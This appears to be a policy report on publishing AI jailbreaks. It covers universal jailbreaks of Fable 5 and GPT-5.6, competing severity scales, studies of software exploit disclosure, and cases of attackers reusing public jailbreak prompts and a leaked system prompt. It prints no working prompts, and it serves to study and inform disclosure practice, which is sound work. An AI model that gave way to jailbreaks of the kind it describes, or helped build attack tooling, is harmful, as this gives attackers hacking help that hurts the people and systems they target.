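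The count of jailbreaks depends on the definition. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. 0DIN ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against the model on launch day and found 11 that worked, but lost access before it finished testing. From the same catalogue, 91 had worked against Opus 4.8 and 130 against Opus 4.7. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for the model, says the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks. All of these statements can be true. 0DIN's figures suggest real progress, but readers can't judge how much the 11 jailbreaks matter without knowing what each one unlocked.

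0DIN also blamed Pliny's post for the shutdown, but Anthropic and most press accounts attribute it to the Amazon report. If those accounts are right, Pliny's jailbreak reached more people but had less effect than the one in Amazon's private report.

No developer can build a model without jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. If finding a jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, every model would have to be withdrawn, so companies and governments have to judge how serious each jailbreak is.

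### Why GPT-5.6 stayed available

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 broadly available in July, even though the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), some of these worked on long tasks that the model carries out by itself, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, and they appeared to leave its skills intact. This seemed much worse than anything in Amazon's report. GPT-5.5 had a similar history. According to The Decoder, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, then couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix because of a configuration problem.

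Some of the difference in treatment is reasonable. The institute could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of its monitoring system, which a real attacker could not. It reported the jailbreaks privately before launch, which gave OpenAI time to respond. OpenAI had also found that GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. Amazon's bypass, by contrast, worked on a product the public was already using.

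But the institute expected to find more, so the risk remained. Tolerating that risk while requiring the removal of Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak seems inconsistent. Timing and Anthropic's poor relations with the administration probably mattered at least as much as severity.

OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes a model dozens or hundreds of steps. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each step gets worse results for rapidly increasing effort. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle, provided it doesn't also make the model less capable.

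OpenAI measured the danger of the best universal jailbreak its own automated search had found, using a set of cybersecurity tasks called CyberGym. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking on, the attack initially succeeded 10.0% of the time, and after further repairs it never succeeded. Readers can judge the danger much better from these figures than from a screenshot, and OpenAI could publish them without revealing the attack.

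### Anthropic's severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is another name for uplift, measured against the tools attackers already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, if misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if many of the answers are wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
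- Breadth is how many kinds of target or attack the jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort, and how little skill with AI models, someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the jailbreak in the first place.

The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. The assessor can raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. For this reason, the assessor could raise the level of almost any serious jailbreak of an open-weight model.

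*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a request that only produces a database attack from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, Amazon's technique gave no capability gain and would also be CJS-0. If the technique opened the full abilities of Mythos, as FOX Business reported, it would score near the top for both capability gain and breadth. If such a scale had existed in June, the two sides would still have disagreed, but about a specific claim they could have tested.

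### The same jailbreak before and after posting

Suppose an independent researcher finds a jailbreak that gets expert-level help with several kinds of cyberattack, with severe consequences if anyone misuses it. She tells only the developer, which trusts her to keep it confidential. Later, someone else gets hold of the jailbreak and posts it on X. Under Anthropic's draft, the scores would compare as follows:

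| Axis | While she keeps it confidential | After someone posts it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | Above 0, since it works on several kinds of attack | No change |
| Ease of weaponisation | Depends on the effort an attacker needs once they have it | No change |
| Discoverability | 0 | The maximum |

The total rises by the full value of the discoverability axis, even though the model and the jailbreak haven't changed. If the new total falls in a higher band, the level rises too. Ease of weaponisation stays the same because Anthropic scores it assuming the attacker already has the jailbreak.

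This supports withholding the most dangerous jailbreaks, such as the supposedly universal one that Pliny withheld in July, but not keeping every jailbreak secret. A jailbreak that gives no capability gain stays at CJS-0 even after it's published, so by this measure publishing it does no harm.

The rule also gives developers a reason to keep finders quiet, since silence lowers the official severity of flaws in their own products. And it gives too little weight to the risk that others will find the same flaw, which Anthropic itself cited in November as a reason to shorten embargoes on software flaws. The draft gives the maximum score to a jailbreak so easy to find that it is effectively public, but 0 to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, so an easy jailbreak found by a discreet researcher could receive either score. Scoring jailbreaks by how easily others could find them would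 be safer.

Anthropic doesn't say who counts as a trusted reporter. The UK AI Security Institute would presumably qualify, but a pseudonymous hobbyist might not, even if they report the jailbreak only to Anthropic.

CNAS proposes a rival scale whose publicity axis is more useful to someone deciding how much to publish, because it separates a technique people can read about from a prompt they can copy. In Anthropic's draft, a technique gets the full score once it is public, so a general description might count as heavily as the working prompt. A researcher who leaves out the prompt to slow attackers down should get some credit. The other CNAS axes cover how many subjects the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are, and whether the jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or a task the model carries out by itself.

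### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, which changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that a huge number of programs rely on. Suppose a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, the month it became public, when no other tool could find it. The jailbreak would get a high severity level because it would have given attackers something new and dangerous. If a jailbreak led a present-day model to find the same flaw, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner now detects it, and the level would fall to CJS-0.

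This is sensible for judging a single jailbreak, since an attacker gains nothing by using a difficult jailbreak to get what an ordinary scanner provides. But the baseline includes other AI models, so as they all improve, a jailbreak that would once have been rated critical can be rated zero, even though it is just as useful for breaking into a hospital's computers. The scale is a reasonable guide to whether removing one model would make people safer, but it would be a poor way to notice that all the models had become dangerous.

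Publishing one jailbreak could also lower the score of another. If someone posted a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6, attackers could use that model's hacking abilities. A later jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocked only the same abilities would then add nothing to the baseline. So a company could benefit, at least on paper, when a competitor's safeguards fail publicly.

### Who should do the scoring?

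In the Fable dispute, Anthropic chose the models for comparison, ran the tests and reported the result. A company has a reason to conclude that a jailbreak of its own product adds nothing, and that conclusion alone sets the level at CJS-0. The rule against lowering a calculated level doesn't help if the first calculation is too low.

Resilient Cyber compares this to how some software makers rate the severity of flaws in their own products, and expects the same doubts about credibility. It would prefer that an industry body run the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for flaws in AI. The article's writer helped to found that project, so he isn't a neutral judge of who should run the scale.

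CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from several companies, judge its severity and authorise public disclosure. Testing across companies would be a clear improvement, because someone other than the developer could check the baseline. The power to authorise disclosure is more worrying for independent researchers, who might wait a long time for permission to publish. The government was also a party to the Fable dispute, and its agencies might be no more impartial about the next one than Anthropic would be.

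An independent researcher can check a jailbreak's breadth by trying more requests, and she knows how much effort the jailbreak took. Capability gain is harder for her to measure, because she would need access to several models and enough knowledge of hacking to tell whether their answers would help an expert.

0DIN uses a scale that avoids this difficulty by leaving out attackers' existing tools. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates a score from 0 to 10:

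Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30S + 0.30F)

V is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of tested models it affects, and S is the share of subjects on which it works. F is the average fidelity, or how much of the forbidden content the model provides. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on models from 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with a fidelity of 80%, scores 6.95.

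The formula is easier to check than Anthropic's scale, and posting the jailbreak doesn't change the score. It also counts how many companies share a weakness, so the finder knows how many to warn. But it is a worse guide to danger. A jailbreak that got every model to repeat widely available material in full would score 10. One that worked perfectly on every subject, but only on one of the ten models, would score 6.65 even if its answers were new and very dangerous.

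### What the severity scale leaves out

Anthropic's draft covers only cyberattacks. 0DIN's scale also covers drugs and chemical and biological threats, according to *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026). Extending Anthropic's scale to biology would take more than new examples, because the scale gives the most weight to help for experts. In OpenAI's threat model for biology, one of the main dangers is that a model helps a novice make a known weapon. A jailbreak that is useless to a virologist could therefore still be very dangerous if it helps a novice.

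The draft also has no score for harm to users, such as when a jailbroken model encourages a vulnerable person to hurt themselves, which was one of the findings Laborde refused to show. Anthropic based the scale on classifiers that don't cover fraud and scams either. A CJS-0 rating therefore means only that a jailbreak gives hackers little that is new.

The draft also doesn't consider where a model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is minor in a shop's chatbot but serious in an agent that controls a company's servers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 rating for software flaws on which Anthropic modeled its scale, has the same problem. For years US federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly they had to fix a flaw, although the scores don't reflect whether attackers are using the flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed.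 CISA has since replaced those rules with a method that takes such facts into account. A company can consider these facts for its own systems, but a researcher who posts a jailbreak usually doesn't know where other people have installed the model.

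## In software, do published exploits speed up attacks or repairs?

Once a software flaw is public, vendors tend to patch it sooner and attackers tend to start using it sooner. The largest study of this trade-off found about the same number of attacks whether finders published at once or warned the vendor first, although attacks started and ended earlier after immediate publication. There is less evidence about releasing a working exploit before a patch exists, and most of it favours waiting for the patch.

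### Do vendors write patches sooner?

Supporters of full disclosure have long said that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The main evidence comes from Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, who used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the site that ran the Bugtraq mailing list, to compare how quickly vendors patched public flaws and those still private. In the 2010 version of their study, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one on any given day if the flaw was public. Vendors also patched faster when CERT/CC had made the disclosure, perhaps because a notice from a well-known centre is harder to ignore than a post on a mailing list.

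The raw figures seem to contradict this, but the 2010 estimate is probably the better guide because it took severity into account. The statistics blog Shape of Code (2016) used the group's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 to plot the share still unpatched over time, and the curves contradicted the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. Such a plain comparison can mislead because people may report different kinds of flaw in different ways. If finders report the most serious flaws privately, and vendors fix serious flaws first, privately reported flaws will appear to get patched faster even if publicity speeds up repairs.

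The estimate also predates the widespread use of bug bounties and 90-day disclosure deadlines. A vendor that now expects publication on day 90 is already under some of the pressure the study measured, so publishing on day 1 may add less pressure than it did then.

A patch protects a system only once it is installed, and that can take much longer than writing the patch. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) used data from the security company Kenna on 13 million devices and other assets at nearly 500 organisations. These organisations fixed half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to fix half of those in their Linux and SAP products. Embarrassing a vendor into patching quickly therefore helps much more when its customers get updates automatically.

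### Do attackers attack more?

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied this question using honeypots, decoy computers with no real users, so any traffic that reaches them is suspect. They recorded traffic to 14 honeypots during nine short periods between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to 328 randomly chosen flaws. They could then compare attacks on flaws that were secret, public but unpatched, or patched.

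In the simplest comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a public flaw removed 0.48. A second method, which allowed for lasting differences between flaws, gave an increase of only 0.11 from publication and an increase of 0.17 from patching. A third, which also accounted for how long each flaw had been public or patched, again found that patching a public flaw reduced attacks. The results probably vary so much because attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few popular ones could greatly change the averages. All three methods suggest that publication increases attacks, but none gives a reliable figure for how much.

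The honeypot data also suggest that attackers learn from patches. When a patch came out with the announcement of a flaw, the first attack followed after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed. However, vendors may also have been quickest to patch the flaws that attackers most wanted to use.

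Honeypots mostly attract indiscriminate attacks, so they are a poor way to study an attacker who uses a secret flaw against one chosen company. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for such attacks on 11 million real Windows computers running Symantec's security software. Symantec had kept records of programs people downloaded, including ones nobody recognised as malicious at the time. When a flaw became public and Symantec identified the files that exploited it, the researchers could search the old records for those files.

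A study of 11 million computers found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously reported such early use for 11 of them. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest lasted 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

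Arguments against publication often cite the upper figure, but it compares two different measures. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. Antivirus companies also write new detection rules once a flaw is public, which makes later attacks easier to count. The increase followed the disclosure of the flaw, which often comes with a patch. The researchers had a release date for a public exploit in only four of the 18 cases, so they could not tell how much of the increase came from published exploits.

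Their results also show how secrecy harms defenders. The few organisations that attackers targeted during those 312 days had almost no defence, because there was no patch and antivirus software did not recognise the attack. Attackers lost that advantage when the flaws were disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras note that some buyers of secret exploits pay in instalments, which stop if a patch appears. The prospect of disclosure can also make attackers hurry. In the two weeks before one flaw became public in 2011, attackers sent the file they had used against the security company RSA to 15 organisations.

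### Counting all the attacks

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) comes closest to measuring the overall balance. The study compared flaws that finders published immediately with flaws they first disclosed privately to software or security companies. Its data were 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms.

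Immediate publication made attacks spread faster and reach more of the firms, and it raised the risk of a first attack. But Ransbotham and Mitra explain in a post for LSE Business Review that the total number of attacks was about the same for both methods, because attackers also gave up sooner on the flaws that finders published immediately. The researchers think defenders had put countermeasures in place by then, so attacks no longer worked. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the attackers' behaviour and did not observe the repairs.

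The same number of attacks could cause more break-ins, and so more damage, if they came earlier, when firms are less likely to be prepared. The 960 firms had monitoring equipment and presumably staff to respond to its alerts. A home user or a small charity would probably take longer to react and get less of the benefit.

The effect of immediate publication was larger when people were reporting many flaws at once. Attackers may deliberately choose times when security teams are busy. If so, the large number of AI-assisted reports in 2026 makes immediate publication riskier, even for flaws no more serious than those of ten years ago.

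### What does a working exploit add?

Most flaws never get a public exploit. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) studied 75,807 flaws over six years and found that about 4% had public exploit code within a year. When code did appear, the median delay was two days, although a minority of much later releases raised the mean to 91 days.

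The clearest figures against early release come from Cyentia's report. When somebody released exploit code before a patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Among flaws that attackers used, those with published code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, at six times as many organisations. Early release didn't seem to speed up repairs. Defenders took 63 days on average to fix flaws with early exploits and 53 days to fix the others, and the rules that help security software recognise the attacks also arrived later. The report's conclusions need some caution because it is partly an advertisement for the approach of Kenna, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first.

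In the same report, 6.5% of the flaws published between 2017 and 2020 had exploit code, 3.7% had evidence of attacks, and only 1.3% had both. So about two-thirds of the flaws that attackers used had no published exploit in the data, and about four-fifths of the flaws with published exploits had no recorded attacks. Attackers can clearly work without published exploits, but a flaw with published code was about eight times as likely to be attacked as one without it.

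A flaw that gives a stranger control of a widely used program interests both criminals and security researchers, so it would attract more attacks even if no researcher wrote about it. For that reason, it would be a mistake to conclude that publishing an exploit multiplies the risk by eight. Householder and colleagues found that more severe flaws were slightly more likely to get public exploits. To separate the effect of the exploit from the appeal of the flaw, a study would have to compare flaws that were equally attractive to attackers, and severity scores measure that appeal only roughly.

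Publishing an exploit might also reveal attacks that were already under way, because defenders can use the code to work out what to look for. Jay Jacobs, a co-founder of Cyentia, made this point about a related analysis, according to Duo. The records would then show attacks starting just after publication, even if they had started months earlier. Some of the 98-day gap might therefore come from differences in detection.

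Both problems make publication look worse than it is. So does the shortage of data on secret attacks, because leaving those attacks uncounted makes secrecy look safer than it is. Bilge and Dumitras found 11 flaws under secret attack that nobody had known about, but their method missed 24 others that Symantec's analysts had found by other means.

Patches also complicate the comparison because they reveal flaws. In 2008 Brumley and colleagues showed that a program could automatically turn some patches into exploits. An attacker who can do this doesn't need a researcher's proof of concept. Some of the attacks that follow a published exploit would therefore have happened once the patch came out, even if the researcher had published nothing. This argument is much weaker when the exploit comes before the patch, because attackers have no patched version to compare with the original.

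### How quickly do attacks start now?

Recent figures suggest that attackers now exploit flaws much sooner than they did in 2018. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, uses data from the Zero Day Clock project. Among flaws for which the project has evidence of an exploit, the median time from disclosure to attack fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to zero for those disclosed in 2025 and the first half of 2026. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* estimates that attacks now begin, on average, seven days before the patch comes out. In 2018 Google's figure was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

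The Zero Day Clock's figures fall partly because attackers have had less time to exploit recent flaws. The data end on 1 July 2026, so a flaw disclosed in January 2026 can't show a delay of more than six months, while one from 2018 could show a delay of eight years. Some flaws from 2026 will first be attacked in 2028 or later, which will raise the 2026 median. The trend is probably still partly real. The project counted 273 exploited flaws for 2018 and 620 for 2024, and the share with an exploit at or before disclosure roughly tripled over the whole period, so the number of such flaws must have grown a lot. Better detection could explain some of that growth.

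Google's figure depends on which incidents its investigators see. They mostly work for large organisations after serious break-ins, which involve secret flaws more often than everyday crime does.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, illustrate how fragile all such numbers are. They work at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, and sell no security product. They gathered public records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks and traced each date back to its source. About two-thirds of the supposed attack dates were actually the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw. CISA, for example, listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021 because its catalogue opened that day. In the CIRCL data, 1,041 attack dates fell on days when somebody added a large batch of flaws.

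Their first attempt also contained an error. One source had recorded the day an exploit was published as the day attacks began, and this accounted for 40% of the attack dates. Anyone using those data to study whether published exploits cause attacks would have concluded that, in every such case, publication caused attacks immediately.

After corrections, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 2,389 flaws with evidence of an attack after disclosure, with a median delay of 298 days. This doesn't contradict the Zero Day Clock's figure of zero, since a catalogue may list a flaw long after attacks begin and the CIRCL sample includes many older flaws. They could date both the attack and the patch for only 590 flaws. For 59 of those, evidence of an attack came before evidence of a patch, typically by about a week. For 307, evidence of a patch came first, by a median of 188 days, although the real attacks may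 have started much earlier than the catalogue dates.

A delay of zero or less is also weak evidence of the effect of publishing. If attackers were using a flaw before anyone disclosed it, the disclosure did not start the attacks, and often someone disclosed the flaw because they had noticed the attacks. Publishing can still make things worse by spreading knowledge of the flaw from one group of attackers to hundreds.

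### What have AI-written exploits changed?

AI models can now write many exploits, which should shorten the time attackers need after a disclosure or a patch. It is still unclear how much they have shortened it. *Certifying Ghosts* warns that its data do not prove that AI caused the fall in the median, and much of the fall happened before models could do this work well.

The evidence about what the models can do is better. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites ExploitBench, a US government test in which models try to develop working exploits for software flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. The two lower scores matter more for publication because the public could use those models, although with restrictions on hacking. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a later model, also wrote its own exploit in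 the Trail of Bits test.

Mosk studied what happened when the large US companies in Project Glasswing got early access to Mythos Preview, comparing them mainly with Chinese technology firms, which could not use it. Relative to the comparison firms, the companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not change, but the share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, about two-thirds of its earlier level of 1.4%.

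The fall in the share is less impressive than it sounds, because the share halves if a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers use the same number as before. The steady number of exploited flaws is more informative, because it suggests that attackers did not take advantage of the extra disclosures. But the companies had found most of these flaws in their own products, and attackers did not have Mythos Preview. An amateur who publishes an exploit for an unpatched flaw creates a much greater risk. Mosk also measured when vendors released fixes, not when customers installed them.

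Glasswing also affected outside researchers. Those who had previously worked only on the participating companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. If those other companies are slower to repair flaws, outside researchers will more often have to decide whether to publish an unfixed one.

AI weakens the case for withholding an exploit after a patch is released, but there is still reason to wait for the patch before publishing details. A model still needs to be pointed to the right part of the code, and a detailed report does that.

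### When does publication reduce harm?

The studies measure two quantities that pull in opposite directions, how often attackers strike and how long people stay exposed. In an essay from 2000, which Arora and colleagues cite, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that the damage depends on both. A simple break-even rule puts them together. Let a be the number of attacks per day and T the number of days until users have protection. Publication lowers the harm when:

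a(public) × T(public) < a(secret) × T(secret)

Suppose attackers use a secret flaw ten times a day, and it will take 180 days for users to get protection. Publishing the flaw triples the attacks. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Choice | Attacks per day | Days exposed | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it secret | 10 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Publish, and the vendor and users hurry | 30 | 30 | 900 |
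| Publish, and they hurry a little | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Publish, and nobody hurries | 30 | 180 | 5,400 |

Publication halves the harm if exposure falls to 30 days. It makes no difference at 60 days and triples the harm if nothing gets fixed any sooner. In general, if publication multiplies the attacks by some number, it has to divide the exposure by more than that number to reduce the harm.

The rule can be applied to the real estimates only roughly. If publicity makes a patch 2.5 times as likely each day, and that chance stays constant, the average wait for a patch falls to 40% of what it was. Publication would then reduce harm as long as attacks stayed below 2.5 times their previous rate. Bilge and Dumitras measured increases from twofold to far higher. But Mitra and Ransbotham counted attacks directly and found about equal totals, so immediate publication made little net difference to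 the firms they studied.

A finder who wants to use the rule usually doesn't know the most important number, the rate of secret attacks. If nobody else has found the flaw, that rate is zero, and publishing can only add attacks in the short run. The case for publishing is much stronger if criminals have been using the flaw for months. Evidence that attackers are already using a flaw should count for more in the decision to publish than the finder's annoyance with the vendor.

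The rule also treats all attacks as equal. One secret attack on a hospital or a dissident may do more harm than a thousand automated attempts that fail, and the attackers who obtain secret flaws tend to be those who choose their targets. Publication can shift harm from those few targets to many other people. Ransbotham and Mitra point out that poorer and less sophisticated people may bear more of that harm.

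The rule leaves out effects beyond the flaw itself. Telang and Wattal (2005) found that software companies lost market value when someone announced a flaw in their products, which gives them a reason to write safer programs. It is less certain that they do. Rescorla (2004) found little sign that software improved enough to justify disclosing flaws, while Ozment and Schechter (2006), with more data, concluded that disclosure did improve security.

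Researchers also usually have options between permanent secrecy and immediate publication. In a 2004 theoretical model, Arora, Telang and Xu found that neither extreme was best, and that a limited period of secrecy could push vendors to deliver a patch on time. Disclosing a flaw but withholding the exploit may also shorten the exposure without raising attacks as much as full publication would.

All of this assumes that publication leads someone to fix the flaw or protect themselves from it. If nobody can do either, publication doesn't shorten the exposure, and any increase in attacks has no offsetting benefit.

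## Have public demonstrations made AI systems safer or easier to misuse?

Nobody has measured the effect of public demonstrations on AI systems the way Ransbotham and Mitra measured it for ordinary software. Criminals and terrorists do use jailbreaks, but investigators have rarely traced one to a published demonstration. Companies can often block a particular jailbreak within days of hearing about it, and they usually learn as much from a private report as from a public one. Publication helps most when a company has ignored a private report, though even then the company doesn't always fix the problem.

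### Who gains when someone publishes?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) to explain when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. OpenAI had recently delayed the release of GPT-2, and both sides of the dispute over that decision were borrowing arguments from software security.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that attackers gain from a publication only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have got it anyway. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but unlikely to discover it alone. A working jailbreak prompt is usually a finished tool, so it extends that zone to people with very little skill.

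Publishing an attack helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, if more people start working on it as a result, and if a good solution exists and can reach everyone who needs it. Outside software, the last condition is often the hardest to meet. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

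Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which are hard to change. This reasoning applies better to the fake-news generators and cloned voices they discussed than to jailbreaks, because the maker of a hosted model can block a jailbreak for all users at once, although the block may not hold.

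They also rejected the excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same thing, and argued that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This argument is a problem for people who post jailbreaks on launch day, since each of them can say that the others would have posted one anyway. It is a weaker objection to publishing an attack that criminals have already found.

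If this account is right, jailbreaks become more dangerous to publish as safeguards improve. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to get past an early version of the company's classifiers. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Posting a jailbreak that anyone could find in ten minutes saves an attacker only ten minutes, but posting one that took a skilled person 50 hours could give it to many people who would never have found it.

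### Do attackers copy published jailbreaks?

In 2023, effective jailbreaks were easy to find. For the study *Do Anything Now*, Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, so publicity evidently didn't get it blocked quickly. The study didn't measure how many people used the prompts to cause harm.

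Newer work is more encouraging. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary chats, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking, while the models' answers had become less toxic over time. It concluded that defences were improving faster than attacks, but warned that academic research might be the only source of novel and complex jailbreaks, so publishing them could disrupt the balance between attack and defence.

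Both conclusions need some caution. Toxic language is a poor measure of whether a model gives dangerous help, and it could have declined because of better training in general, private reports or public jailbreaks. A simple attack can still be serious. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6, so people no longer have to invent every jailbreak themselves.

The clearest link between a published prompt and a real attacker comes from *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), a Google report that described jailbreak attempts on the company's Gemini models as "basic and based on publicly available prompts". According to Computer Weekly, Google had seen only a "handful" of such cases. In one, an advanced hacking group, of the kind governments often back, copied public prompts into Gemini. TechTarget reports that the attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards failed.

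In this case, an attacker found the published prompts, but they didn't help. Google may have been able to block the prompts because they were public, though the reports don't establish that. Google could also see only what happened on its own models, and its figures would not include attacks that succeeded undetected.

By 2026, attackers seemed to need other people's prompts less. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described hackers linked to China and North Korea who were using AI to look for software flaws. Google called one group's way of jailbreaking Gemini "simple" and did not trace it to any publication.

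There is better evidence that attackers use published software flaws. Google saw some of them experiment with a public collection of more than 85,000 old reports from WooYun, a Chinese bug bounty platform, to make a model better at finding flaws. The hacking group APT45 sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and check proof-of-concept exploits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a data thief who appeared to collect bug bounty submissions while researching targets. He also claimed to have earned legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he was extorting.

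These reports of software flaws were useful to attackers because they described real systems, some of which may still have been vulnerable. The attacks suggest that AI makes old disclosures more useful to attackers, because a model can read far more of them than a person can, but they don't show that the victims would have been safe if the reports had not been published.

### Misuse that needs no jailbreak

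Much AI misuse consists of requests that look innocent. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose operators asked ChatGPT for social media posts, code to automate logins and help formatting data. A model is unlikely to refuse such requests, so publishing a jailbreak would hardly affect this kind of misuse.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and that attackers were using AI to do familiar things faster. Michael Flossman, who leads the team responsible, told reporters that in those cases the models had refused clearly malicious requests (WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*). The security company Sophos studied underground forums and found that only a limited number of criminals had built generative AI into their toolkits (*AI in the underground*).

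OpenAI's reassurance is more than a year old, and newer evidence is more worrying. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that individual criminals had attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a team of specialists a year earlier. Some gained access with stolen keys to other people's AI accounts, which did not depend on anyone publishing a jailbreak.

Anthropic also reported finding no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. In June, during that period, Pliny publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. The finding is consistent with Anthropic's claim that its classifiers still worked, since at least one case might have appeared if Pliny's post had given criminals a powerful new tool. It does not prove the claim, because Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks that summer and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

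### Trim and the forums

The case that comes closest to connecting a public leak with a criminal product involves a Russian-speaking hacker who calls himself Trim. Maor (2026), in *Cato CTRL Insights*, describes how Trim posted a jailbreaking tutorial for Claude Opus on a criminal forum on 13 March 2026. On 21 June he returned with an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites. It used Claude Opus 4.8, the Chinese model GLM-5 and 14 conventional scanning programs. Trim said its instructions for Opus came from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, the hidden text that guides a model's behavior.

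Pliny is an obvious possible source. The alphasignalai newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* reports that he posted what he called the full Fable 5 system prompt within about a day of the model's release on 9 June. That was 11 days before Trim announced his product.

But nobody has shown that Trim used Pliny's copy. Maor doesn't identify the source of the leak, and a user of another criminal forum claimed on 10 June to have extracted the text himself. Willison notes that Anthropic also publishes its models' system prompts, including Fable 5's. The official text may differ from the leaked one and may have appeared later.

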